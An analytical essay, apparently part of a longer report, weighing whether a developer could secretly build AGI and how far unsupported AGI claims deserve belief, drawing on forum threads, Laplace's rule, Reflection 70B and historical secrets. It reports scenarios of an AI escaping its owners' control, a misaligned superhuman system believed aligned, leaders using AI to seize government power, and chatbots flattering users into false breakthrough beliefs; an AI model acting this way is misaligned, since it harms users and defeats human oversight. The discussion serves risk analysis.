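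The sample is small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They also asked about release, not disclosure, which is a larger problem for the case that advanced AI would be hidden. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, mention an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before its planned release. Outsiders couldn't use the model, but they knew it existed and roughly what it could do. The interviews are therefore good evidence that researchers expect developers to withhold such models, but much weaker evidence that they expect developers to hide them.

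How much a developer gains by withholding a system depends on how much the system speeds up research. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from the start of April 2026, puts the speedup from AI tools at about 1.6 times for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, progress in algorithms also requires computing power for experiments, and overall progress also comes from larger training runs and more data.

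If a developer sold such a system to a rival for six months, a speed-up of 1.2 would let the rival make 7.2 months' worth of progress, a gain of about five weeks. A speed-up of five would let it make 30 months' worth, a gain of two years. This assumes that the rival could use the system as well as its owner, which is generous. Still, it suggests why a company might sell research tools today but refuse to sell much better ones later, so the sales record of current companies is a poor guide to what they would do with AGI.

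### Fewer people, and money from older models

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the secret lasts six months is then about 74% if fifty people know it, and about 0.25% if a thousand do.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* and Kokotajlo both expect AI to reduce the number of people a secret project needs. The former describes a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers, who have no friends outside the company to confide in and no career to protect. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to need fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two secret Google projects. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would reorganise around such a small team, because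 they tend to respect their employees' preferences and are slow to change direction. The author found these points reasonable but thought senior leaders could set up such a team if they wanted one.

The AI systems of early 2026 weren't good enough for this. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that on typical engineering work inside Anthropic, the company's best internal model did better than a human engineer about half the time on tasks that would take the human five hours. That is a lot of help, but such a company still needs most of its engineers. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average before 2025, with AI writing over 80% of it. The amount of code can overstate the gain, because people shift towards tasks that AI makes easy and the code is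 often sloppier. More output per person also doesn't reduce the number of people who know what the model can do, unless the company moves people off the work or keeps them from learning about it.

A secret project also needs money, and income from weaker models could provide part of it. It is hard to say how much, because the post's cost range is very wide and comes from holding training costs fixed and extrapolating, which its author admits is naive. But most of the data centres would already exist when the intelligence explosion began, paid for by investors who believed they were financing a normal AI business. The company could then move computing power from customers to research. If the explosion lasted only a few months, it might be over before the company had to raise money again.

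This is a good answer to the argument that investors would force a company to reveal its progress, but only if the company already has a large business. A start-up with no products has no customers to take computing power from. It would have to persuade investors to pay for the secret project, and would probably have to tell at least some of them what it had.

The author took all of this into account in reaching the verdict of "somewhat unlikely, but plausible." This is less confident than Kokotajlo's prediction, partly because it is about hiding the whole period in which an AGI builds its successors, which is harder than hiding a finished AGI for some months.

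### Using a hidden capability without revealing it

A secret AGI is worth little to its owner unless the owner can use it, and most uses leave traces. The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about this problem, also published in *Nautilus* as "The Last Invention of Man." A small team called the Omegas, working inside a technology company, builds Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at programming other AIs. Within a day it has redesigned itself several times, and the team needs money to continue.

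Prometheus starts with small jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tasks such as transcribing audio. The team earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on rented computers. But the supply of tasks is limited, and the team can't earn more than about a million dollars a day without attracting attention.

Computer games would make far more, and the Omegas think they could soon earn $10 billion from them. A security specialist on the team talks them out of selling games. The games would have to run on customers' machines, which might give Prometheus a way to escape, and a curious customer might take the code apart and wonder what had written it. The team rules out most other software for the same reasons.

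They choose films instead, starting with animation so that nobody asks who the actors are. Their media company earns 10 million dollars a day within a month and over 100 million a day after three. By then its success has people speculating about whether it has a powerful AI, and the team spends some of the revenue spreading a cover story.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives a main cost range that starts at 10 billion dollars. The Omegas would need 27 years to earn that much at a million dollars a day. At 100 million a day they would need only 100 days, but outsiders were already guessing the truth when their income reached that level. Prometheus needs much less money than a real project probably would, which makes the Omegas' secret easier to keep.

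The risk of exposure also adds up over time. If each visible use of a hidden system had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of keeping it secret through 69 uses would be about 50%. An owner would therefore want to save the system for a few very valuable uses, or find uses that nobody outside can see.

Research is the obvious way to use an advanced AI while keeping it hidden. When the Omegas develop better computer hardware than anyone else has, they don't sell it, but use it only to upgrade Prometheus. The results of AI research can stay inside the company in the same way. The trade-off between using and hiding a capability is therefore weakest for AI research, which is the use that the secret intelligence explosion argument depends on. The trade-off becomes stronger as soon as the owner wants money, political influence or a cure for a disease.

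The story is fiction, and the cover story works because Tegmark wrote it that way, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a secret is to hold. But it suggests that outsiders should look beyond announcements and scientific papers. In the story, investment firms notice that their trading algorithms have stopped working because someone keeps outsmarting them, and new companies launch one astonishing product after another. A silent laboratory whose owners suddenly and inexplicably succeeded in other businesses would be a much better candidate for a hidden AGI than one with no visible income.

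### Fast progress, rivals and users

Some parts of the argument would hold even if AI improved slowly and several companies were close together. Others need much stronger assumptions:

| Step in the argument | Does it need very fast progress? | Does it need a single leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers announce AGI some months after building it | No | No |
| Research is a better use than sales | It needs a large speed-up of research, which could arrive gradually | No, but a rival's release would reduce the benefit of withholding |
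| Few people have to know | It needs AI that can replace researchers, however slowly that arrives | No |
| An intelligence explosion ends before outsiders notice | Yes | No, but every company involved has to stay quiet |
| A small group gains power over everyone else | Mostly | Yes, or a few leaders who cooperate |

A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* objected that its scenario seemed to require a sudden jump in capability. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its internal progress becomes three times as fast, each new release would contain what used to be eighteen months of improvement.

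This explains how the public could be taken by surprise, but such releases would also reveal the acceleration. A company that wanted to hide it would have to hold back its best models too, which the author expects. The commenter was still not persuaded that the outside world would see a jump, since capabilities might accelerate slowly and predictably, and a more intelligent system is not always much more useful.

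Keeping the secret depends on the explosion being short. Over three months, a company could get by with its existing data centres and customers. Over three years, it would have to replace staff who left, buy new chips, and either release better public models or explain to investors why they had stopped improving. Rivals would also have more time to make the same discoveries.

The author said that perhaps three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at the same time, and that the argument was not especially sensitive to this number. That seems right about whether any one company could keep a secret, but less convincing about whether the public would remain unaware that AGI existed. If each of the three had an 80% chance of staying quiet for some period, and their choices were independent, the chance that all three did so would be only about 51%. The commenter saw an advantage in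 having only one or two possible leaders, because governments would then know which companies to watch.

Competition can also be a reason to withhold a model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, argues that a company with a long lead should sell access to its models at a high price, while companies that are level should compete through products built on them. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having narrow leads, and suggests that a company in that position might do best to keep its top model to itself and build products that others can't match. The article acknowledges that this would probably destroy the income from selling access to models, just as the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also rejected the idea that week. A company following this plan would still show what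 its model could do through its products, so outsiders could fairly easily guess that it had an advanced system.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought competition and the need for money would outweigh the reasons for secrecy. One, a start-up founder, said people overrate the chance of secrecy because researchers think about superintelligence while companies think about raising "another $20 billion every year". Others expected the government to step in, and one predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself, which assumes the FBI would know about the system.

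Kokotajlo accepts that an AGI would also be hard to conceal if it had to learn continuously from millions of customers. But he expects that hiding AGI will be feasible if someone builds it in the next few years, and says he would be glad to be wrong.

He doesn't show that users are unnecessary, and the evidence is mixed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in April 2026 that AI systems do best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as many programming problems. Developers can generate and check such problems without customers. The same source reported much less progress on tasks that are very hard to check. AGI as defined here would have to do those well too, and judgements from real users might be valuable training data for them. A developer could instead hire experts to give those judgements, or collect data from people using an older model. Secrecy becomes very difficult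 only if the newest system needs a very large and varied group of users.

### Whether hiding it would be wrong

Kokotajlo argues that developers could hide AGI and that they shouldn't. Either claim could be true without the other, and he separates them when he recommends that chief executives make a conditional promise. They would say that training AGI in secret may turn out to be impossible, but that if it is possible, it would be unsafe and unethical, and they won't do it.

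One of his reasons is that a secret project would leave only a few dozen people to work out whether the system was *aligned*, meaning that it had the goals and limits its developers intended. An even smaller group of company leaders and officials would decide which safety warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. He estimates that with more openness, 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower could go into studying the system and checking the safety arguments.

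His other reason, which applies even if the system is perfectly aligned, is that the people who controlled it might be able to use it to take over the government. They might also be tempted by less extreme abuses, such as using it to avoid being tried for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would lead to an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. The best protection, in his view, was for responsible people to build AGI first. He changed his mind because he came to believe the race was happening anyway, and that China would learn about the project even if the American public did not, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was kept from Congress. He also came to think that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them. He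 says he isn't confident in these views.

The weakest part of this argument is probably the claim that publicity wouldn't help rivals much. Chinese intelligence might learn about an AGI project anyway, but a smaller American competitor might not. If that competitor heard that a particular capability exists, it could work out which research to pursue and raise money for it more easily. Whether this makes openness a mistake depends on how much publicity helps rivals, and on whether a closer race would lead companies to spend less on safety. Kokotajlo's proposal to keep the weights secure while publishing capabilities and safety arguments reduces the risk from terrorists more than the risk of helping rivals.

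The argument about power also applies to systems that are not secret. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who complained in June 2026 that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier AI research while hindering others from doing the same. Howard thought a company that wanted AI research to slow down should stop its own staff from using the model this way, though he would prefer to open such research to everyone. Everybody already knew the model existed, and disclosure alone wouldn't have met his objection because the imbalance came from who could use it.

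To interpret a laboratory's silence, an outsider mostly needs to know whether the laboratory could hide an AGI and whether its leaders would want to. Whether hiding it would be right matters only because the leaders' beliefs about that affect what they do. A leader who agrees with Kokotajlo's present view is more likely to disclose, but one who holds his earlier view might hide an AGI out of a sense of duty. Tegmark's Omegas are idealists of this kind, who believe that someone worse will build the system if they don't. A developer's reputation for caring about safety is therefore a poor reason to expect it to tell the public.

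## The case that unsupported claims of finished AGI deserve almost no credit

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and believe in an AGI that doesn't exist. Anyone can announce one, and a person with no reputation to lose risks almost nothing by doing so falsely. People who give such claims almost no credit usually start by pointing to the many confident claimants who turned out to be wrong.

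### The FinalState exchange

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong. It explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell didn't recommend donating to the institute, which worked on making future AGI safe. A user called FinalState commented: "I am in the final implementation stages of the general intelligence algorithm." FinalState worked alone, gave no evidence, and wanted collaborators who wouldn't take the credit.

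The first reply pointed out that everyone who had said this before had been wrong, and asked what made this case different. FinalState never really answered, and promised to write a paper a few minutes after finishing the program.

Another commenter thought someone about to finish an AGI would be unlikely to mention it on a public forum or worry much about personal credit. A third thought the first successful developer might well work in secret, because a small team with its own money gains little by publicising its plans. A team that is making no progress has more reason to publish. If these two commenters are right, FinalState's announcement was weak evidence *against* a working AGI.

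When someone then asked for probabilities, one commenter gave 0% for a working AGI, since FinalState admitted it wasn't finished, and 2% for one within a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, replied that he would once have given 2% to EURISKO destroying the world. EURISKO was an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules. Yudkowsky thought 2% was too high for "a random guy on the Internet" by perhaps five orders of magnitude, which makes the probability about one in five million.

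Another commenter accepted a one in ten million chance of success for an internet user who wants to build AGI and is willing to work at it. For a person picked at random, the same commenter put the chance at no more than one in ten billion over a decade.

Some readers suspected that FinalState was joking. One put the chance that FinalState was sincere at between 40% and 50%, but noted that this hardly mattered. A lone claimant is much more likely to be honestly mistaken than to be right. Assuming that only a sincere claimant could succeed, learning that FinalState was sincere would raise the chance of success from one in ten million to about one in four million at most.

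### Laplace's rule of succession

The 2% came from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. It estimates the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed. If s out of n earlier attempts succeeded, the estimate is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The commenter assumed about fifty earlier failures. With 48 failures and no successes, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (48 + 2), which is 1 in 50, or 2%. Dividing successes by attempts would give zero, but 48 failures don't show that something is impossible.

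The rule follows from Bayes' rule if we make two assumptions, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows. Every attempt must have the same unknown chance of success, θ, independently of the others. And before the first attempt, every value of θ from 0 to 1 must be equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. When every attempt so far has failed, the derivation goes like this:

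1. If the chance of success is θ, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)^n.
2. Bayes' rule weights each possible θ by that probability, so low values gain weight as failures accumulate.
3. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the weighted average of θ. That is the integral of θ(1 − θ)^n from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of (1 − θ)^n.
4. The first integral is 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second is 1 / (n + 1), so the answer is 1 / (n + 2).

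Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He put the start of history 5,000 years back, which gave him 1,826,213 sunrises and no failures. The rule then gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Many people found this absurd and blamed the rule, which is meant for someone who knows only the count. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts that Laplace himself had added that the odds on a sunrise would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what governs days and seasons.

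One commenter objected to the uniform prior because it ignored what the commenters knew beyond the number of failed claims. Before anybody has tried, a uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance that fewer than one in a thousand claims of AGI by lone programmers are true, which is a strange thing to believe. Even after 48 failures, that prior still implies a 95% chance that more than one in a thousand are true.

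The same commenter suggested looking at past claims to be close to achieving something that seemed equally hard and confusing. A uniform prior gives a 1 in 11 chance that the first ten attempts all fail, and a 1 in 101 chance that the first hundred do. The commenter thought long runs of failure were substantially more likely than that for feats that hard. The person who had given the 2% estimate accepted the criticism but didn't know where to find a better prior, and preferred a cautious figure to a wild guess.

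Tom Davidson later worked on this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He wanted to estimate when anyone would build AGI, and found "severe problems" with using Laplace's rule. One large problem, according to the forum discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, is that the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Davidson's alternative lets the user choose that chance based on common sense and the history of other technologies. In its simplest version, if the first attempt has a chance f of success, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1 / (1/f + n). Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule.

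Here is what his version gives for a claimant like FinalState, with three possible starting points:

| Chance given to the first attempt | After 48 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,048 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,048 | 1 in 1,001,000 |

In the top row the answer comes almost entirely from the number of failures, and in the bottom row almost entirely from the starting point. The most sceptical estimates in the thread, at one in ten million, can't come from the record of failures, because nobody has counted ten million failed AGI projects. They have to come from a view about how hard AGI is and how much one person can do alone. That view may well be right, but it needs to be defended with arguments about AI.

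The choice of prior matters more when the record is short. According to Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, the rule does particularly badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait for success.

### Which failures to count

Commenters in the thread also argued about which earlier attempts resembled FinalState's. One asked how a lone programmer had ended up in "such a promising reference class" as one with only fifty failures. By their conservative count, the failed attempts at AGI included tens of academic research programmes, tens of doctoral dissertations, tens of businesses, and hundreds each of hobby and undergraduate projects. If that adds up to 600 failures, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt about a 0.17% chance of success.

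The commenter who had offered the 2% estimate replied that most of the academic projects had worked on narrow AI, systems for one kind of task. The critic accepted some of this but still thought one in fifty was generous. The commenter then reread the original comment, realised that FinalState's project had no university behind it, and lowered the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude, to between one in 5,000 and one in 50,000.

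Both sides had a point, because the rule treats all attempts as equally promising. Adding a few hundred undergraduate projects to the count lowers the estimate for everybody, including a well-equipped research team that has little in common with them. Leaving them out makes the estimate too high for a hobbyist. The estimate also depends on whether we count everyone who *tried* to build AGI or only the smaller group who said they were nearly finished. FinalState belongs in the smaller group, but nobody in the thread had a list of its members.

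The same trouble arises when the attempts are periods of time. In Davidson's model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, each calendar year counts as one attempt by the whole field. Laplace's rule then gives the field a 50% chance of success in its first year, but counting days instead of years raises that chance to 99.7%. The choice of unit determines the estimate for a new field, though it matters little once the record is long.

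One commenter argued that if a finished AGI would have killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the success, so a record showing only failures would be weaker evidence than it looks. The commenter didn't know how to correct the rule for this. Most claims probably don't need the correction, since it applies only to an AGI that kills everyone soon after it is finished, and there are better reasons to doubt a lone programmer's claim.

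### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Suppose there really was a one in ten million chance that FinalState was about to build an AGI that would kill everyone. With about seven billion people alive in 2012, the expected number of deaths would be 700. Anyone who compares risks by multiplying probability by harm might conclude that the claim deserved urgent action.

This is a version of *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a stranger with no evidence demands money and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Several people in the thread recognised it. One thought such a claim was "worth at least a comment", while another was dismayed that regular users took it seriously.

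The fullest reply argued that trying to suppress such an implausible project would do social harm and take up time and effort better spent elsewhere, and that together these would far outweigh the risk of leaving it alone. It also gave a strategic reason to refuse. People who know that someone gives in to such threats have an incentive to make more of them, so a known policy of never giving in leaves them no reason to try.

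The second point assumes that the claimant wants something and responds to incentives, so it is a weak reason to ignore an honest crank. A better one is that the announcement carries almost no information. If FinalState's comment didn't raise the probability of a dangerous AGI, then other hobbyists working quietly that year were just as dangerous. A one-in-ten-million risk that justified action against FinalState would justify the same action against all of them, which nobody would accept.

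The commenter who explained the strategic argument thought it didn't cover a "Pascal's Gift", a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. An investor who hears an AGI claim faces roughly this situation. But a similar incentive applies, because funding unsupported claims attracts more of them. If it brings in ten times as many people without a real system, and no more people with one, the chance that any given claim is true falls to about a tenth of what it was.

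Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument in the post. Some people had told him that, given the stakes, "even an infinitesimal chance" of the Singularity Institute being right was enough reason to donate. He disagreed, and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to disagree too. Small probabilities can still matter, but the minute or two that one commenter spent asking FinalState for evidence seems about the right amount of effort.

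### Prothean Systems

FinalState gave readers nothing to check, but Prothean Systems, a small group looking for investors, invited researchers to verify its work. It announced that it had "surpassed AGI". As its main evidence, it said it had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test, in 0.887 seconds.

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer best known for finding faults in databases, took up the invitation. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation tasks, so Prothean could not have solved 400 of them. Prothean had also written that the test had no training data, but it has 1,000 public training tasks. Prothean told researchers who wanted to check the result to download the tasks from an address that didn't exist, and it hadn't published the code they were supposed to run.

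Kingsbury then compared the company's online demonstration with its advertising:

| What Prothean advertised | What Kingsbury found |
|---|---|
| A system that runs on the user's own device and uploads nothing | Typing in a question set off two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database |
| "Memory DNA", which compresses data in nine stages | A single call to a free compression library, based on a method from 1984 |
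| "Guardian", which detects sensitive data and keeps the system aligned | Three text patterns that look for things like e-mail addresses, card numbers and passwords |
| A "semantic bridge" that connects any two concepts | A formula that counts letters and takes words from a fixed list |

With the last of these, "cat" and "dog" have six letters in total, so the program connects them with the words "system", "design", "architecture" and "implementation". It would connect "war" and "tea" with the same words, because they also have six letters.

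The white paper's mathematics was no better. One formula gave a tree of data with six nodes a height of eight, which would take at least nine nodes. Another, meant to measure the system's quality, produced a "transcendence score" by averaging four ratings between 0 and 1, multiplying the result by about 1.618, and keeping only the part after the decimal point. A system with an average rating of 0.61 would therefore score 0.99, a slightly better one with 0.62 would score 0.003, and a perfect one would score 0.62.

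Prothean could have answered that the demonstration was a toy and the real system was private. But a private system wouldn't explain why Prothean said the test had 400 tasks when it didn't. Getting the size of the test wrong suggests that Prothean probably never ran it.

Kingsbury suspected, from the prose and the code's history, that a large language model had produced most of the material. He warned that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that some people come away from long conversations convinced they have made a scientific breakthrough. If he is right, the white paper is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2012. A long technical document used to take weeks of work, which deterred some people who had no real results, but now almost anyone can produce one in an afternoon.

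### Reflection 70B

Some claims come from people with a real company and a real model. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the AI start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open model. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes. Shumer was claiming that a tiny team had overtaken much larger developers, though not that it had built AGI. The announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 79.7% on MATH, a harder one.

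Shumer had published the weights, so outsiders could run the tests. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the public model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, though not as well as he had announced, and the testers couldn't see which model was producing the answers. Some users suspected this version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which the team denied.

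Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. In October his partner Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a fuller account and the code for the tests. He said a bug had inflated some of the original scores, and he now reported about 95% on GSM8K and 71% on MATH.

The quick correction was possible only because Shumer had released the weights. If he had offered only the private server, the argument could have gone on much longer, and if he had offered only the scores, it might never have ended. The episode also suggests that an unsupported claim can be partly true. A sceptic who gave Reflection no credit would have been wrong about some of its scores, but much closer to the truth than anyone who believed the announcement.

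### Secrecy for good reasons

A sceptic has to account for researchers who withhold their work because they think it is dangerous. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most new results to itself unless it specifically decided to publish them.

One reason was that ideas for making AI safe might also help someone build a dangerous AI sooner. Another was that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share. Writing up results for outsiders would also take time that MIRI wanted to spend on research.

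Critics objected that nobody could check the work and that it looked like very little from outside. This worry predated the policy. When the Singularity Institute talked of keeping any AGI advances secret, one forum user imagined a potential donor asking how the research was going, hearing from the institute's representative that the best part was that it was all secret, and backing slowly away.

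A defender of MIRI admitted that the incentives are bad, since people can claim private insight into dangerous matters and never have to account for it. But the defender argued that insisting on publication would be worse if some ideas really could help cause a catastrophe. The defender proposed separating funding from trust. Donors could support researchers whose public writing showed real understanding, much as a university gives a professor tenure, without accepting conclusions drawn from work nobody else had seen.

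Tenure seems a sensible compromise, although donors still have to judge whether the secret work is worth paying for. One critic accepted tenure but thought that, without evidence, outsiders should assume there is almost no chance that any particular researcher's secrets are enough to produce AGI. Many people in the field say they have such secrets, and some have done fairly impressive public work, but it is far less impressive than the claim would require. The critic added that researchers can give evidence without revealing the secret, for example by demonstrating what it can do.

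In December 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders thought the research programme had largely failed. Its two years of secrecy, adopted for serious and sincere reasons, had not concealed a breakthrough. One case can't establish a base rate, but it shows that a group can have a good reason for secrecy without having a success to hide. MIRI had never claimed a finished AGI, and it volunteered the bad news. A group that did claim one, and cited danger as its reason for showing nothing, would be asking for much more trust.

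### Claims from laboratories with a record

The best reply to the sceptic is that the record of lone claimants is weak evidence about laboratories that have already built some of the world's most capable models. Laplace's rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so counting both groups as "people who said they had AGI" ignores most of what we know about them. FinalState had one programmer and no published results, while a frontier developer has thousands of staff, enormous computing power and earlier systems that outsiders have used.

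A better prior for such a laboratory starts with the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Davidson's method as a useful outside check on more detailed forecasts, which may all share the same errors. Suppose this method and other evidence give a 10% chance that somebody builds AGI in a particular year, and that one laboratory accounts for a fifth of that chance. Its prior for the year is then 2%, the same figure that seemed ridiculous for FinalState.

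Now suppose the laboratory announces that it has succeeded. If there is a 50% chance that it would announce a real success that year, and a 1% chance that it would announce a false one, because a false claim would hurt its reputation, the likelihood ratio is 50. The announcement then raises the probability of success from 2% to about 51%. The same ratio would raise a lone claimant's probability from one in ten million to only one in 200,000, and even that ratio is far too high for someone with no reputation to lose. These inputs are invented, but any reasonable ones would leave the laboratory's claim far more probable than the lone claimant's.

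Giving unsupported claims almost no credit is a good rule for claimants with no track record but a poor one for frontier developers, because their record is itself a kind of support. For example, OpenAI's earlier models made its claim of a gold-medal result in mathematics plausible before anyone had read the proofs.

The sceptic can still fairly reply that a record supports only claims of the kind it contains. Laboratories have often shown that a new model does better on a particular test. A claim to have AGI is much broader, and a company can make it true by choosing an easy definition. False claims may also carry less risk than the example assumes, especially when company leaders say that AGI has arrived without giving a definition or a test. If the chance of a false announcement is 10% instead of 1%, the probability that the company has AGI is only about 9% after the announcement.

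A new laboratory with famous founders falls somewhere in between. Their earlier work justifies giving its claim a much higher prior than a stranger's, since they have shown that they can build advanced systems with the right colleagues and equipment, but it is not evidence that the new project has worked.

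## Whether a large project can be kept out of sight

Building an advanced AI takes chips, electricity, buildings and people, and somebody may notice these even if the laboratory publishes nothing. People who expect AGI to become visible tend to think nobody could hide a project of that size. Those who expect secrecy often point to the Manhattan Project, which was enormous but unknown to most Americans until it had succeeded.

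### The Manhattan Project

Between 1942 and 1945 the United States built the first atomic bombs at a cost of about 2 billion dollars. The project employed around 125,000 people at its peak and built towns in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, and neither did most members of Congress, who approved the money. Harry Truman got his first full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, and the public learned of the project that August, when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

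So a government can hide the purpose of 125,000 people's work from almost everyone for three years, but this government had advantages that an AI company couldn't count on. The country was at war, and the censorship office asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic research. The army could take over remote land, control who left it and read the scientists' mail.

Even so, the Soviet Union learned the secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. Both acted mainly out of political conviction, so better pay wouldn't have stopped them. The scientific leaders at Los Alamos also wanted researchers to discuss problems freely across teams, which probably sped up the work but let a single spy learn a great deal. A secret AI project would face the same trade-off between speed and secrecy.

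The case fits Kokotajlo's expectation that a rival state would learn about an AGI project while the public didn't. Security at AI companies gives little reason to expect that a project could be hidden from such a rival. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the consultancy Gladstone AI studied data centre security for a year and concluded that spies could steal models from the top sites then operating. It thought the most advanced sites under construction were probably just as exposed.

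### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the American effort from an absence of published papers. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split, or *fission*, spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched Western journals in a library for reactions to this discovery. He found none, and noticed that papers on fission had disappeared altogether. He concluded that the Americans were probably working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

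Flyorov had the right explanation. In 1940 American physicists had agreed to hold back papers on fission that might help Germany, and the journals cooperated.

Missing papers are usually weak evidence, as with the laboratory that never publishes. Flyorov had much better evidence because he knew how much physicists normally published on fission, which was about a hundred papers in 1939 alone. These physicists worked at many universities, so a run of bad results at one of them couldn't explain why they had all stopped publishing on fission together. Many physicists had left their research for wartime work on radar, which was a more plausible explanation. But that would have reduced the number of papers on every subject, and the journals were still printing other physics.

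Suppose Flyorov had first put the chance that the Americans had a weapon project at 20%. Suppose also that fission papers would vanish like this 80% of the time if there was a project and 5% of the time if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 16, which raises his estimate to 80%. These figures are illustrative, but it's hard to find plausible ones that leave the silence uninformative.

He had detected a serious effort, but it was still a long way from a bomb. The first controlled chain reaction came in December 1942 and the first bomb test in July 1945. His letter may not have mattered much. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, and historians disagree about how much he influenced Stalin.

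A similar sign in AI would be if researchers at several rival companies all stopped writing about one method within a few months. Outsiders would struggle to spot this today because frontier developers already say little about how they build their models.

### Alchian and the share price

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute, wanted to know which metal was the fuel in the new hydrogen bombs. A colleague who knew wouldn't tell him. Alchian looked up which companies produced the candidates, which included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's price had risen sharply while the others had hardly moved, and lithium was the right answer. Alchian circulated a paper about it, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it. Newhard (2014) tells the story in *The stock market speaks*,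 based on Alchian's later recollections.

The paper no longer exists, so Newhard redid the study with share prices from 1953 and 1954. The United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on March 1, 1954. Within three weeks, Lithium Corporation shares were up 48%. They finished the month up 28%, while the Dow Jones index of large companies rose 2.3%. Over the year, they gained 461%. Some of that gain came in the two months before the test, which Newhard thinks points to inside information.

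These numbers don't quite match Alchian's memory. He recalled a rise from two or three dollars in August to about 13 dollars in December, before the test, whereas Newhard found little movement during 1953. Alchian may have mixed up the years. Investors also had some public information to go on. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that lithium might be "the H Bomb metal", and the commercial outlook for lithium was good, though Newhard doubts that ordinary news could explain such a large rise.

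The method worked because Alchian already knew that the bomb project existed, had a short list of candidate metals, and could find a small company whose fortunes depended on one of them. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because they were too big and varied for one metal to affect their share prices. Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI developer, so one secret order would hardly move its share price either. The share price of a small maker of cooling equipment or gas turbines might reveal more.

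### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. *Public-key cryptography* removes that step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts and protects communications, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found a different one. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

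This secret was far easier to keep than the Manhattan Project's. A handful of mathematicians did the work, and Cocks later said his part took about half an hour. They didn't need a factory or any unusual supplies, and GCHQ made little use of the result, so outsiders had nothing to notice.

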